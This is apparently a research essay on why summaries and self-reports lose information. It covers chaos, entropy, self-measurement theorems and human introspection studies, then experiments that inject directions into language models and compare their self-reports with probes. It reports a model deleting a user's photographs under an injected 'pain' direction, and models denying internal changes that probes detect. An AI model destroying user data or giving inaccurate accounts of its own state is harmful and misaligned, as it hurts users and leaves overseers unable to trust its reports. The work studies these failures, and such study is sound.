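Repeated observation can identify the starting point only if the observations eventually separate every pair of starting points. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University call a division of the possible states *generating* if an endless record of which part the system is in corresponds to just one starting point. Splitting the numbers at 1/2 does this for the doubling map. Lecture notes from the University of Vienna consider a different division of the same map, into numbers between 1/4 and 3/4 and the rest. Starting from 0.7, the answers to "is it between 1/4 and 3/4?" are yes, yes, no, yes, no. Starting from 0.3, the path is 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, and the answers are the same. The two paths are always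 mirror images around 1/2, and mirror-image numbers get the same answer, so even an endless record of the answers is a lossy summary that cannot separate 0.3 from 0.7.

### Systems without a shortcut

Wolfram (1985) argues in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no general method can predict them faster than simulating each step. By contrast, physicists can calculate a planet's position next century without tracing every moment in between. His main argument concerns *universal* systems, which can imitate any computer. If a method could always predict a universal system faster than the system runs, the system could imitate that method and would then have to run faster than itself, which is impossible.

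Irreducibility is harder to define exactly. The simple definition is that one can reach step $n$ only by going through all the earlier steps. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) objects that a system should still count as irreducible if a calculation could go through slightly different steps and take just as long. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give a definition that allows for this, and prove that no calculation of an irreducible system's $n$th state can be faster than the simulation.

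Prediction can be hard even when no information is missing. A language model failed to predict the cellular automaton rule 30 in the experiment by Finzi and colleagues, but anyone with the complete starting row can work out row 1,000 by hand, given enough time. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram distinguishes irreducibility from chaos in the same way: chaos theory showed that prediction requires complete starting conditions, whereas irreducibility can make prediction laborious even for someone who has them.

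*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an online essay, cautions that proving no shortcut exists is extremely difficult, so "no shortcut known" usually means that researchers have not found one, though someone may later. The two-source argument, by contrast, needs only one pair of sources for a complete proof.

### A gas described by pressure and temperature

A description of a gas usually gives a few measured quantities, such as pressure, temperature and volume. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Edwin Jaynes (1992) contrasts this with the *microstate*, the position and velocity of every atom in the gas, which may have $10^{24}$ atoms. The microstate is the source and the measured quantities are the summary. The summary's fibre contains every microstate that fits the measurements.

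If everything in a snapshot of the gas in a rectangular box is reflected from left to right, each molecule that was in the left half is now in the right half, but the pressure, temperature and volume are the same. These quantities therefore cannot determine which half a particular molecule is in, even at the moment of the snapshot.

The detail is missing because the description never included it, not because the laws of motion destroyed it. In classical mechanics, each microstate of an isolated gas leads to exactly one later microstate, and running the laws backwards recovers the earlier one. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, relies on a related fact, Liouville's theorem. The possible microstates occupy a volume in the space of all positions and momenta, and this volume stays the same as the gas evolves.

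Chaos also makes a gas hard to forecast. *The Structure of Opacity* recounts a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry, in which the gravitational pull of one electron at the edge of the observable universe makes the motion of gas molecules unpredictable after about 50 collisions. Someone who knew the molecules' positions almost exactly could therefore follow them for a short time, but someone who knew only the pressure and temperature could not locate them even before the first collision.

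Physicists measure how much such a description leaves open by its *thermodynamic entropy*:

$$S=k\log W$$

Here $W$ is the volume of the fibre and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which sets the units. Jaynes concludes that entropy is a property of the description, not of the microstate. Two experimenters who choose to measure different quantities can correctly assign different entropies to the same microstate.

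He imagines that argon comes in two kinds that behave identically except that only one dissolves in "Whifnium", a substance nobody has discovered yet. Suppose a box has one kind in its left half and an equal amount of the other in its right half, and someone removes the partition. A physicist who knows about the two kinds calculates that the entropy rises by one bit per atom, because each atom could now be in either half. A physicist who thinks all argon is the same calculates no rise, even though the atoms move in the same way.

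As with sufficiency, the experimenter makes a choice, but the result is then a fact that measurements can check. However, someone who secretly controls an additional quantity could appear to the experimenter to violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease.

Detail that a description leaves out can also reappear later. Jaynes gives the example of *spin echoes*, in which atomic nuclei act like tiny magnets. A sample shows no overall magnetisation, then becomes strongly magnetised without further intervention because of what experimenters did to it earlier. Measuring only its present magnetisation would not distinguish it from an ordinary unmagnetised sample, but someone who also knew its history could predict the echo. The history therefore acts as side information.

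Change over time does affect which summaries are useful for forecasting. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth considers a chain of states in which each depends only on the one before, as in a game of Telephone. By the data processing inequality, information about the first state never increases along the chain. Since it can't fall below zero, it approaches a limit, and eventually each step loses almost none of it. Wentworth argues that energy, volume and the number of molecules are good summaries of a gas because they are conserved, while other details eventually disappear.

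His gas example depends on quantum uncertainty, which collisions amplify. If the gas were deterministic and reversible, a complete snapshot would determine every earlier state, and detail would be lost only when someone summarised the gas. A description by pressure and temperature would be lossy with or without quantum uncertainty.

### The unlimited-reader test

A summary lacks the information needed to recover a detail if even a reader with unlimited computing power and the exact laws could not do so. If such a reader could, an ordinary reader's difficulty must come from too little computing power, a poor method or the wrong laws.

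The Senior Apprentice in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) is such a reader. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the entire future. Frigg and colleagues separate its powers into unlimited computation, exact knowledge of the laws of nature and exact observation. The Senior Apprentice has the first two, but her observations are imprecise. She cannot say exactly what a chaotic system will do, but she can work out sound probabilities, because she knows how every possible starting state would develop.

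| What the reader has | Question | Would the unlimited reader succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| First $k$ digits of a number | What is digit $k+1$? | No |
| First $k$ digits, doubling map | What is the leading digit before step $k$? | Yes |
| First $k$ digits, doubling map | What is the leading digit at step $k$? | No |
| Leading digit at each of 20 steps | What were the first 20 digits at the start? | Yes |
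| Complete starting row, rule 30 | What is row 1,000,000? | Yes |
| Pressure, temperature and volume of a gas | Which half of the box is a given molecule in? | No |
| Exact microstate of an isolated classical gas | Where will that molecule be in an hour? | Yes |

The first and third rows concern the same digit, once without any change over time and once after $k$ steps of chaos, and the unlimited reader cannot recover it in either case. The answer for rule 30 doesn't depend on whether anyone finds a shortcut, because the unlimited reader can always run every step.

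We can work out whether an unlimited reader would succeed without having one to consult. The two-source argument can show that she would fail. To show that she would succeed, it is enough to have a procedure that always gives the right answer, even if it is too slow to use in practice, as with RSA.

The test also separates missing information from mistakes about the laws. Frigg and colleagues add a Freshman Apprentice, who has unlimited computing power but a slightly inaccurate law. In their example, the apprentices forecast a pond's fish population as a proportion of the maximum it can hold. The Freshman's law is never wrong by more than 0.005 over a single week. When both apprentices start from the same 1,024 possible values, their forecasts overlap fairly well after four weeks but barely overlap after eight. The Freshman then gives a high probability to outcomes that do not happen. Correcting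 his law would fix this without adding anything to the summary.

Wolfram asks whether a pattern in a cellular automaton will eventually die out. The starting pattern and the rule determine the answer, but no program can settle every such question in a finite time. A reader who runs the automaton will see the pattern die if it does, but if it survives, she may never know that it always will. To answer every such question about an unlimited future, an "unlimited" reader must be able to complete infinitely many steps.

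## The argument that self-reports are incomplete

A *self-report* is what an agent says about its own internal state, reasons or dispositions. It summarises that state, much as pressure and temperature summarise a gas, so the limits on summaries apply to it. They lead to a short argument:

1. An agent produces its report from its internal state.
2. There are fewer possible reports than relevant internal states.
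3. At least two relevant states therefore lead to the same report.
4. A reader who has only the report cannot tell those states apart.

Suppose a warehouse robot keeps track of whether its battery is low, whether its arm has jammed and whether something is blocking its path, so it has eight possible internal states. It reports by showing a green, yellow, red or blue light, so at least two states must share a colour. By the two-source argument, nobody can tell from that colour alone which of those states the robot is in.

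The limit still applies to a robot that sometimes picks its colour at random. If there are $n$ equally likely states and $r$ possible reports, a reader names the right state with probability at most $r/n$. She names one state for each report, and the probability that the robot is in that state and gives that report is at most $1/n$. Summing over the $r$ reports gives at most $r/n$, which is 50% for the robot.

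The second premise covers only *relevant* states because every agent has internal differences that nobody needs to know about. For example, an engineer looking for a fault may not care about the exact temperatures of the robot's motors. Someone has to decide which differences matter before counting the states.

### How much a reply can carry

A language model writes its reports in tokens. If its vocabulary has $V$ tokens, there are $V^K$ possible replies of $K$ tokens, so a reply $Y$ carries at most $K\log_2 V$ bits about the internal state $X$:

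$$I(X;Y)\le H(Y)\le K\log_2 V$$

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StateBridge*, apply this bound to messages that one AI agent sends to another. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, a 64-token message carries at most about 1,101 bits. The real figure is much lower, because most 64-token sequences are gibberish that no model would write.

A model's internal state takes up far more space than the 64-token message. An *activation vector*, the hidden state for one token at one layer, might contain 5,120 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 81,920 bits, about 74 times the most the message can carry. Copying out this one vector exactly could take about 4,800 tokens, and the model computes a vector like this for every token at every layer.

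However, 81,920 bits is the vector's storage size, and the vector may hold much less information than that. A computer can use 16 bits to store whether a light is on, but the answer still carries at most 1 bit of information. In an ordinary language model with fixed weights (its learned parameters), the activations depend only on the tokens so far. A 20-token prompt can therefore put the model into at most $V^{20}$ different states, and identifying one of them takes at most about 344 bits. A 64-token reply is long enough to repeat the whole prompt, which would identify the state, so the second premise is false in this case.

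The premise becomes more plausible with longer conversations. There are far more possible conversations of 4,000 tokens than replies of 64 tokens, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, different prompts lead to different hidden states. The number of replies should be compared with the number of states the model might actually be in, which nobody can work out from the size of its memory.

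Peng and colleagues also tested whether models could use what text leaves out. Four copies of a model worked on a problem in turn, as planner, critic, refiner and judge. In one version, each copy passed text to the next. In another, each passed on the last 64 hidden states of its message, adjusted to resemble the next copy's usual input vectors. Across four models, average scores were between 2.8 and 4.1 percentage points higher with hidden states than with text. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered one model's average from 82.4% to 48.8%, so extra vectors alone do not explain the gain.

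Peng and colleagues suggest that the hidden states carried signs of the model's confidence and traces of alternative lines of reasoning. This is plausible. A model will often write "yes" whether it gives that word a 60% or a 95% probability. But the scores don't show what the extra information was, or whether the text had lost it or only made it harder to use.

One of their examples has the same problem. They gave the critic only the last 16 hidden states of a medical plan and asked it to restate the plan. Its restatement included *koilonychia*, the medical term for spoon-shaped nails, which wasn't in the last 16 tokens of the plan. The earlier part of the plan mentioned flat nails, so the hidden states may have carried this detail. But those 16 tokens also included the diagnosis, Plummer-Vinson syndrome, and koilonychia is a well-known sign of it, so the critic could have produced the term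 from the diagnosis alone.

### Incomplete reports can still be right

A report that leaves out most of the state can still answer a question perfectly. If the robot's light is red whenever its arm has jammed and green otherwise, the light is sufficient for determining whether the arm has jammed, even though it gives no information about the battery or the path. The answer to a yes-or-no question needs only 1 bit, whether the full state has 3 bits or 81,920.

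The count therefore shows only that a reader cannot always identify the complete state, not that the answer to a particular question is missing. Proving that an answer is missing requires a pair of states like those in the two-source argument, and finding such a pair requires knowing how the agent produces its reports.

The count does limit how well one report can answer many questions at once. Suppose a state consists of independent binary digits $X_1,\dots,X_n$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The information that the report carries about the separate digits cannot add up to more than it carries about the whole state:

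$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}I(X_i;Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

If there were 81,920 such digits, a report of 1,101 bits would carry an average of about 0.013 bits per digit. By Fano's inequality, a reader could then identify a randomly chosen digit correctly at most about 57% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

This is a limit on reports written before anyone asks a question, but it depends on the digits being independent, and the numbers in an activation vector are not. If a few facts about the conversation determine most of those numbers, a short report of those facts could answer many questions.

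### Longer reports and follow-up questions

A reader can recover more detail if the agent writes more or answers follow-up questions. Someone who asks the robot about its battery, arm and path needs only three one-bit answers to learn which of the eight states it is in.

This works only if the process that writes the answers has access to the whole state. Suppose the robot's reporting program reads the battery and arm sensors but has no connection to the path sensor. The program will give the same answers whether or not something blocks the path, so a thousand questions will leave the reader no wiser. If $Z$ is the part of the state that the reporting process reads and $Y_1,\dots,Y_k$ are all its answers, the data processing inequality gives

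$$I(X;Y_1,\dots,Y_k)\le I(X;Z)$$

This assumes that the questions do not depend on the state. Someone who can see the blocked path may reveal it to the robot by asking about it.

The bound does not depend on the length of the report. An agent with limited access to its own state may still talk fluently and at length, and may even give a plausible answer about the part it cannot read. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular agent has such a blind spot, since neither the size of its state nor the length of its answers can show this.

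Time can also limit what follow-up questions reveal. Answering the first question may change the agent's state, and the agent can then answer a question about its earlier state only if it kept some record of it.

### Readers who can rerun the model

The argument concerns a reader who has only the report, but someone studying a language model may have much more. In an ordinary model, the weights and the tokens so far determine every activation. The model may choose its next token at random, but the chosen token appears in the transcript. A reader who has the weights, the complete input and the sampled tokens can therefore recompute the activations by running the same tokens through the model.

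The recomputed numbers may differ slightly from the originals because computers round the results of long sums, and different hardware may add the terms in a different order. The reader should also use the original output tokens instead of letting the model choose new ones, since one different token could change the rest of the conversation.

A reader who has the model's weights and all its input has no uncertainty about the activations, apart from numerical differences in computing them. The model's self-report therefore adds zero bits about the activations, however detailed it is. The same report may leave an ordinary user with thousands of bits of uncertainty, because the user doesn't have the weights and may not see all the input, such as instructions from the company that runs the service. How incomplete a self-report is therefore depends on what its reader already has.

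Recomputation needs an exact record. The reader will recompute a different state if the company has replaced the weights with a newer version, or if someone altered the activations while the model was running. The transcript also includes hidden reasoning tokens, so a reader who has only the final answer may be unable to reconstruct what led to it.

A reader who has every activation may still not understand them. She has a long list of numbers and may not know which of them, if any, represent the model's confidence, much like someone who has an RSA-encrypted message but not the private key. A truthful self-report could then save her a lot of work, even though she could have calculated everything in it herself.

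She can also test whether a sentence in the prompt affected the model's answer by deleting the sentence, running the model again many times and comparing the answers. A report from a single run cannot replace this comparison, because the question is partly about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

### A system that tries to contain its own picture

The counting argument applies to reports too short to distinguish the states. A different argument applies to a system that tries to represent its own present state completely, even if it has plenty of memory. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or randomly.

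Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, disputes Breuer's conclusions about quantum measurement but accepts the theorem and gives a simple reason for it in the classical case. The observer is part of the whole system, so it can vary in fewer independent ways than the whole. Every nontrivial system therefore has at least one pair of states that leave the observer in the same state, and the observer cannot tell those two apart.

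Suppose a computer has ten bits of memory and uses four of them to record its own state. The whole computer has 1,024 possible states, but the record has only 16, so each record has to stand for 64 states on average. Adding more memory for the record doesn't solve the problem, because the new bits are also part of the computer. A record that used all ten bits would be the state itself, with no memory left over to do the recording.

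The computer must also be able to vary in ways that its record does not. If the four digits in the record always determined the other six, the computer would have only 16 possible states, and the record would identify each of them.

A familiar example of the same problem is a map that lies on the ground in the area it shows. A perfect map would have to include a picture of itself, which would include a smaller picture, and so on. A mapmaker can only draw marks down to a certain size, so the series has to stop and the map has to leave something out.

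Aerts (2018) reaches a similar conclusion in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* using a *diagonal argument*, a proof that constructs a case different from every item on a list. A small version of the argument uses three procedures, each of which examines a procedure and answers yes or no.

| | Examines A | Examines B | Examines C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Procedure B | No | No | Yes |
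| Procedure C | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The next question is whether each procedure answers no when applied to itself. The correct answers for A, B and C are no, yes and no. None of the three rows can match these answers, because each procedure's answer about itself is the opposite of the correct one. The same is true of a list of any length, so no procedure on the list answers this question correctly for every procedure on it.

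Svozil (2016) also uses a diagonal argument, and assumes that a system cannot examine a part of itself without changing that part. This assumption is less natural for computers than for delicate physical measurements, because a program can copy a number in its memory without altering the original. Storing the copy does change another part of memory, though, so the complete state still changes.

These proofs concern either complete self-knowledge or one specially constructed question. They don't prevent an agent from correctly answering most ordinary questions about itself, such as whether it is uncertain or used a particular fact. They also concern an agent's knowledge of its present state. The agent could save a copy of that state to a separate disk and study it later, or a second machine with more memory could record the entire state.

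### Programs that print their own code

Some programs, known as *quines*, print an exact copy of their own source code. They seem to be a counterexample, since a quine is a finite object that produces a complete description of itself. A quine avoids the endless series of smaller maps by using the same text twice, once as instructions and once as material to copy. An English version is:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

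Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction again, including the part in quotation marks.

But source code is only part of a running program's state. While a quine is printing, the computer must also track how much it has printed. A quine that has printed 10 characters and one that has printed 100 have the same code but are in different states. The code is therefore a lossy summary of the running program, and a quine can print it perfectly without contradicting Breuer's theorem.

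A defender of the counterexample could reply that the rest can be worked out from the code. If a program starts from a known state and receives no input, someone with the code can simulate it and find its exact state after 1,000 steps. But no one can tell from the code alone which step the program has reached now. If the program runs the simulation itself, it will be in a later state by the time it finishes. It can still give a complete account of an earlier state or accurately forecast a simple later one, because only one state is possible at each step.

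A language model receives input, so its weights alone don't determine its current activations. Even if a model could output all its weights, a reader would learn nothing from them about the current conversation. But a reader who also had the transcript could recompute the activations.

### Seeing more letters than one can name

People who briefly see a group of letters often insist that they saw more than they can name. An ordinary report cannot test this claim, because it contains only the letters they still remember. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, avoided this problem by asking people to report only part of the display.

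In his first experiment, Sperling showed five trained people cards of letters, or of letters and numbers, for 0.05 seconds. They wrote down every symbol they could, guessing when they were unsure, and got about 4.3 right on average. That number hardly changed with the arrangement of the symbols or, in a second experiment, with exposure times from 0.015 to 0.5 seconds.

In the third experiment, a tone sounded immediately after the flash. On cards with three rows, a high, medium or low tone meant that the person should report the top, middle or bottom row. The tones came in a random order, so nobody could know during the flash which row they would have to report. The score for one row was therefore a fair sample of all three, and Sperling multiplied it by three to estimate how many symbols were available on the whole card. He compared this with a school exam, which can measure what students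 know with a few questions as long as they don't hear the questions too far in advance.

The largest cards had 12 symbols, in three rows of four.

| Cards with 12 symbols | Average number of symbols |
|---|---|
| Right when reporting the whole card | 4.3 |
| Available when the tone came just before the flash | 9.8 |
| Available when the tone came immediately after the flash | 9.1 |
| Available when the tone came one second after the flash | About 4.6 |

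Sperling converted the 9.1 symbols into 40.6 bits, out of 53.6 bits on the card. By the same conversion, the 4.3 symbols in a whole report come to about 19 bits. He called 9.1 a lower bound because people might have done better under slightly different conditions.

The whole reports were incomplete because the information faded before people could report all of it. The number of possible reports was not the limit, since the answer sheet had a square for every symbol and could have held the complete card. One person lost most of the advantage of reporting a single row within about a quarter of a second, and after one second it had almost gone for everyone. Asking about one row could therefore recover letters that a whole report would have missed, but by then it would have been too late to ask about the other two rows.

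The results depend partly on how people approached the task. When the tone came late, some stopped attending equally to every row and prepared for one in advance. With two-row cards, one person's 40 errors at short delays were split almost evenly between the rows, but 26 of their 30 errors at longer delays were in the row they favoured less. Sperling responded by using larger cards and changing the instructions, and all five people still showed the same decline.

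The experiment also gives an example of a vague but correct self-report. People who said they had seen more than they could name were right, at least in the sense that they could have named other letters if asked in time. Sperling measured how many letters were available to report, so his figures don't show whether people consciously saw all of them.

### Giving the wrong reasons

A person can also give a complete and confident answer that is false. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people are often wrong about the causes of their own judgments. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons,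 and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

The counting argument doesn't explain this mistake. "Because it was the last one I looked at" is a short answer, and the shoppers had plenty of time to give it, but they gave a wrong one instead. Sperling's subjects, by contrast, couldn't report all the letters before they faded. Perhaps the process that produced the shoppers' explanations had no access to the effect of position, just as the robot's program had no connection to the path sensor. Or perhaps the information was available but they didn't use it. We can't tell which from their answers alone.

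In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which made particular answers more likely in a later test. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They were more likely to say that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

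These explanations may have been true for some of the students. If 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, the word pairs made the difference for only about half of the 20% who gave it. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this by comparing the number of students who acknowledged an influence with the estimated number who were influenced. Students underreported the influence for some answers, where none of them acknowledged it, and overreported it for others, where more than twice the estimated number did.

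People also reported influences that the experiments did not detect. Noise from a power saw outside a room where students were watching a film didn't measurably change their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one rating. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description didn't detectably change the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted almost the same effect.

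This last result supports Nisbett and Wilson's proposal that people who give reasons for a judgment often rely on general ideas about what is likely to affect someone, and don't observe the process itself. If so, outsiders with the same ideas should give the same explanations, as the students who had never read the description did. The proposal also implies that people will often be right when the real cause is obvious, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that the speaker observed the cause.

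Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were bad at predicting when people would be wrong, because most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect. Even so, the studies show only that such mistakes happen. They don't measure how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life.

### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

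Some psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also argued that several of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistical tests. When they reanalysed one of these studies, they found clear evidence that people had some access to what had influenced them. They recommended studying when people have access to their mental processes instead of asking in general whether they do.

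A more recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptical interpretations of the stockings study mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may be right that she chose the last pair because it felt softest, and still not know that its position made it feel softer. The study is good evidence that people miss influences like position, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about the reasons they give.

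This reply narrows the conclusion but leaves the practical problem, because someone who asks for reasons often wants to know the cause, and the explanation may not help much with that. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, studied explanations from *choice blindness* experiments, in which an experimenter secretly swaps the option someone chose for one they rejected. Many people don't notice the swap and go on to explain why they chose the option they had rejected. Their explanations can't describe the real reason for that choice, since they never made it.

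Johansson et al. compared these explanations with ones that people gave for their real choices. Using word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning, they found very few differences between the two groups. By the two-source argument, if a real choice and a swapped one can lead to the same explanation, a reader who has only the explanation cannot be sure which kind of choice the speaker was explaining. A better method might find differences that these measures missed. The explanations may be similar because people are good at imitating real reasons, or because their explanations of real choices are also partly guesswork.

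## What experiments on language models' self-reports show

Researchers can test language models for blind spots like the warehouse robot's, because they can set part of a model's internal state, search for it inside the network and then ask the model about it. Such an experiment may show that the information is absent from the state the model draws on when it writes its report, that it is present there but missing from the report, or that the model reports it.

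### Injections and probes

An *injection* changes a model's internal state without changing the text it reads. Researchers first find a *direction*, a list of numbers that represents a concept inside the model. For example, they might average the model's hidden states for sentences about bread and subtract the average for sentences about other things. They then add the direction to the hidden states while the model reads an unrelated text:

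$$h_t\leftarrow h_t+\alpha r\hat v$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state for token $t$ at a chosen layer, $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $r$ is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the injection strength.

In ordinary use, a model might describe its state correctly by guessing from the text, as an outsider could. Guessing this way can't reveal an injected change to that state, because the text is the same with or without the injection. Researchers also run *sham* trials, asking the same questions without injecting anything, to measure how often a model reports a change that didn't happen.

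To find out whether the information is still in the network, researchers train a probe on hidden states with known labels, then test it on new ones. The probe's only input is the hidden state, so if it gives the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, the hidden state contained information that the model didn't report.

### A state that models did not name

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had identified with pain. The direction separates descriptions of pain from similar descriptions of fear, sadness and other feelings. Injecting it also changes what models do. In one test, the open model Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction, in 16% to 29% with a sadness direction, and never without an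 injection.

To test self-reports, Ferrara gave models 120 neutral tasks and injected a direction while they read and answered each one. The model then had to say whether anything had changed and choose from pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, and nothing. Ferrara used three wordings of the question, four injection strengths and two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one with extra training to stop it from denying feelings. Neither version named pain in any of the 2,880 trials with the pain direction. In all 17,640 of its reports, the unmodified version said that nothing had changed, including after other injections.

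The injected state was still present when the models gave their reports. Probes on the hidden state just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy in every model tested. The models' answers to the tasks could account for some of this accuracy, since the injections changed what they wrote, but probes reached only 58% to 77% when the models reread the same answers without an injection.

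Ferrara then trained several models to report the injected state, adding a small set of trainable weights to each. The training transcripts had the same text for every injection, so only the hidden states could reveal the right answer. The trained models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters each named the pain state correctly on all 40 tasks kept for testing.

A method that used the same hidden states succeeded, so the original failure was not an information-theoretic limit. The five options covered all five kinds of trial, so the length of the report was not the obstacle either. Ferrara cautions that the training may have created a way of reporting the state instead of revealing one the model already had. This matters for whether the original model could introspect, but the information was available in either case.

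The unmodified Qwen2.5-32B said "nothing changed" both after the pain injection and after no injection. By the two-source argument, someone who has only that answer cannot tell which kind of trial it came from, even though the model's hidden states contained the information.

"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state. When Ferrara injected it into Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model to complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the model often used words such as "guilty" and "worthless". None of the 160 completions mentioned physical pain. A model could therefore have good reason to reject the label, but this doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-32B denied that anything had changed.

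Another possibility is that the question came too late, after the injection had ended, so Ferrara kept the injection on while the model read the question and answered it. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of its reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports, but with the same injection it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages presented as someone else's writing, so the injection was probably affecting everything it wrote about emotion.

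### What trained models learn to report

The trained models' perfect scores applied only to directions used in training. Ferrara trained one Qwen model and one Llama model on six directions and tested them on five others. When the question was worded as it had been in training, the models named the new states correctly in at most 6% of trials. The Qwen model called sadness "pain", the closest direction it had learned, every time. The models may have learned to recognise particular patterns without gaining a general ability to describe their states. But training may also have taught them to avoid the names of the new states, because those names were never correct answers.

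Detecting a change is easier than naming it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models from seven families whether anything had altered their computation, and none did better than chance. Probes detected the alteration 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another. A model trained for this task correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though it had not been trained on the directions used in the test.

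Qwen2.5-7B, an untrained model, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, but it tended to state less confidence after a real alteration. Given one altered and one unaltered run, choosing the less confident report would identify the altered run 64.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The stated confidence therefore contained some information about the alteration that a researcher would have lost by recording only the yes-or-no answers.

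### How the gap changes during training

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with self-reports at different stages of a model's training. The researchers used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published copies saved during training. The model read nine numbered sentences while the researchers injected a direction into the words of one of them, scaled to four times the typical length of a hidden state. The model had to give the number of the altered sentence. A probe did the same task using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

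| Stage of training | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time (one in nine), so the model did no better than chance at the early stage. But its hidden state already contained nearly all the information needed to locate the sentence. Identifying one of nine equally likely sentences takes about 3.17 bits. A probe had an error rate of 1.7%, so by Fano's inequality at most 0.18 bits were missing, and the hidden state held at least 2.99 bits about the location.

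Further training raised the model's score by 78 percentage points and the probe's by less than one. The early model therefore failed to use information it already had, and further training mostly fixed this.

The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model saw none. A model so early in training may also have trouble answering questions of any kind. Rubin and colleagues tried several settings and chose the one in which the released model's answers were most accurate. When they injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, with the same strength, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. A poor score in one setting therefore doesn't show that a model can never report a change.

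Even when the network's weights were random, before any training, a probe located the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The network's ordinary connections evidently carry traces of a disturbance to later tokens, whether or not the model has learned anything. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that information is present, but it does not show that the model uses the information or represents it as a fact about itself.

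### When models notice an injected concept

Some models do report concepts that researchers inject into their networks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told models made by Anthropic, his employer, that a researcher might inject a thought, then injected concepts such as "dust" or "poetry". A response counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice a thought.

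This is like the messenger who either reports a coin toss correctly or says nothing. If half of all trials had an injection and we count every failure as a "no", a "yes" would be very strong evidence of an injection, but the probability of an injection after a "no" would still be 44%. On average, the answer would supply only about 0.11 of the 1 bit needed to know whether there was an injection.

The same injections did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the result. Even when a model failed to detect an injection, its reply sometimes revealed the concept. After an injection of "ocean", a model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." A reader could learn more from its wording than from its self-report. Similarly, in Ferrara's experiment, models that had received no injection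 read the altered answers as someone else's writing, and at the highest injection strength they recognised pain in 15% to 79% of the answers written under the pain injection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models that detect an injection may only be noticing that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but they did not alter its hidden states directly. The open models Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of frequent detection with few false alarms, but both often described these new trials as injections too. Neither could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart, even when "the text was manipulated" was an option.

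A reader therefore cannot be sure whether an unusual prompt or an injection caused one of these models' reports. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models in the same way, because only Anthropic can inject directions into them. They don't claim that models cannot introspect, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two cases apart. The original result still shows that information about an injection can reach a report, though the report may be less specific than it sounds.

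In another kind of test, models predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' own hidden states. Singh and colleagues found that small classifiers given only the input words, before any of the model's layers had processed them, predicted these labels as well as the models did. Success on such a test therefore doesn't require access to the hidden states.

### Reporting learned preferences

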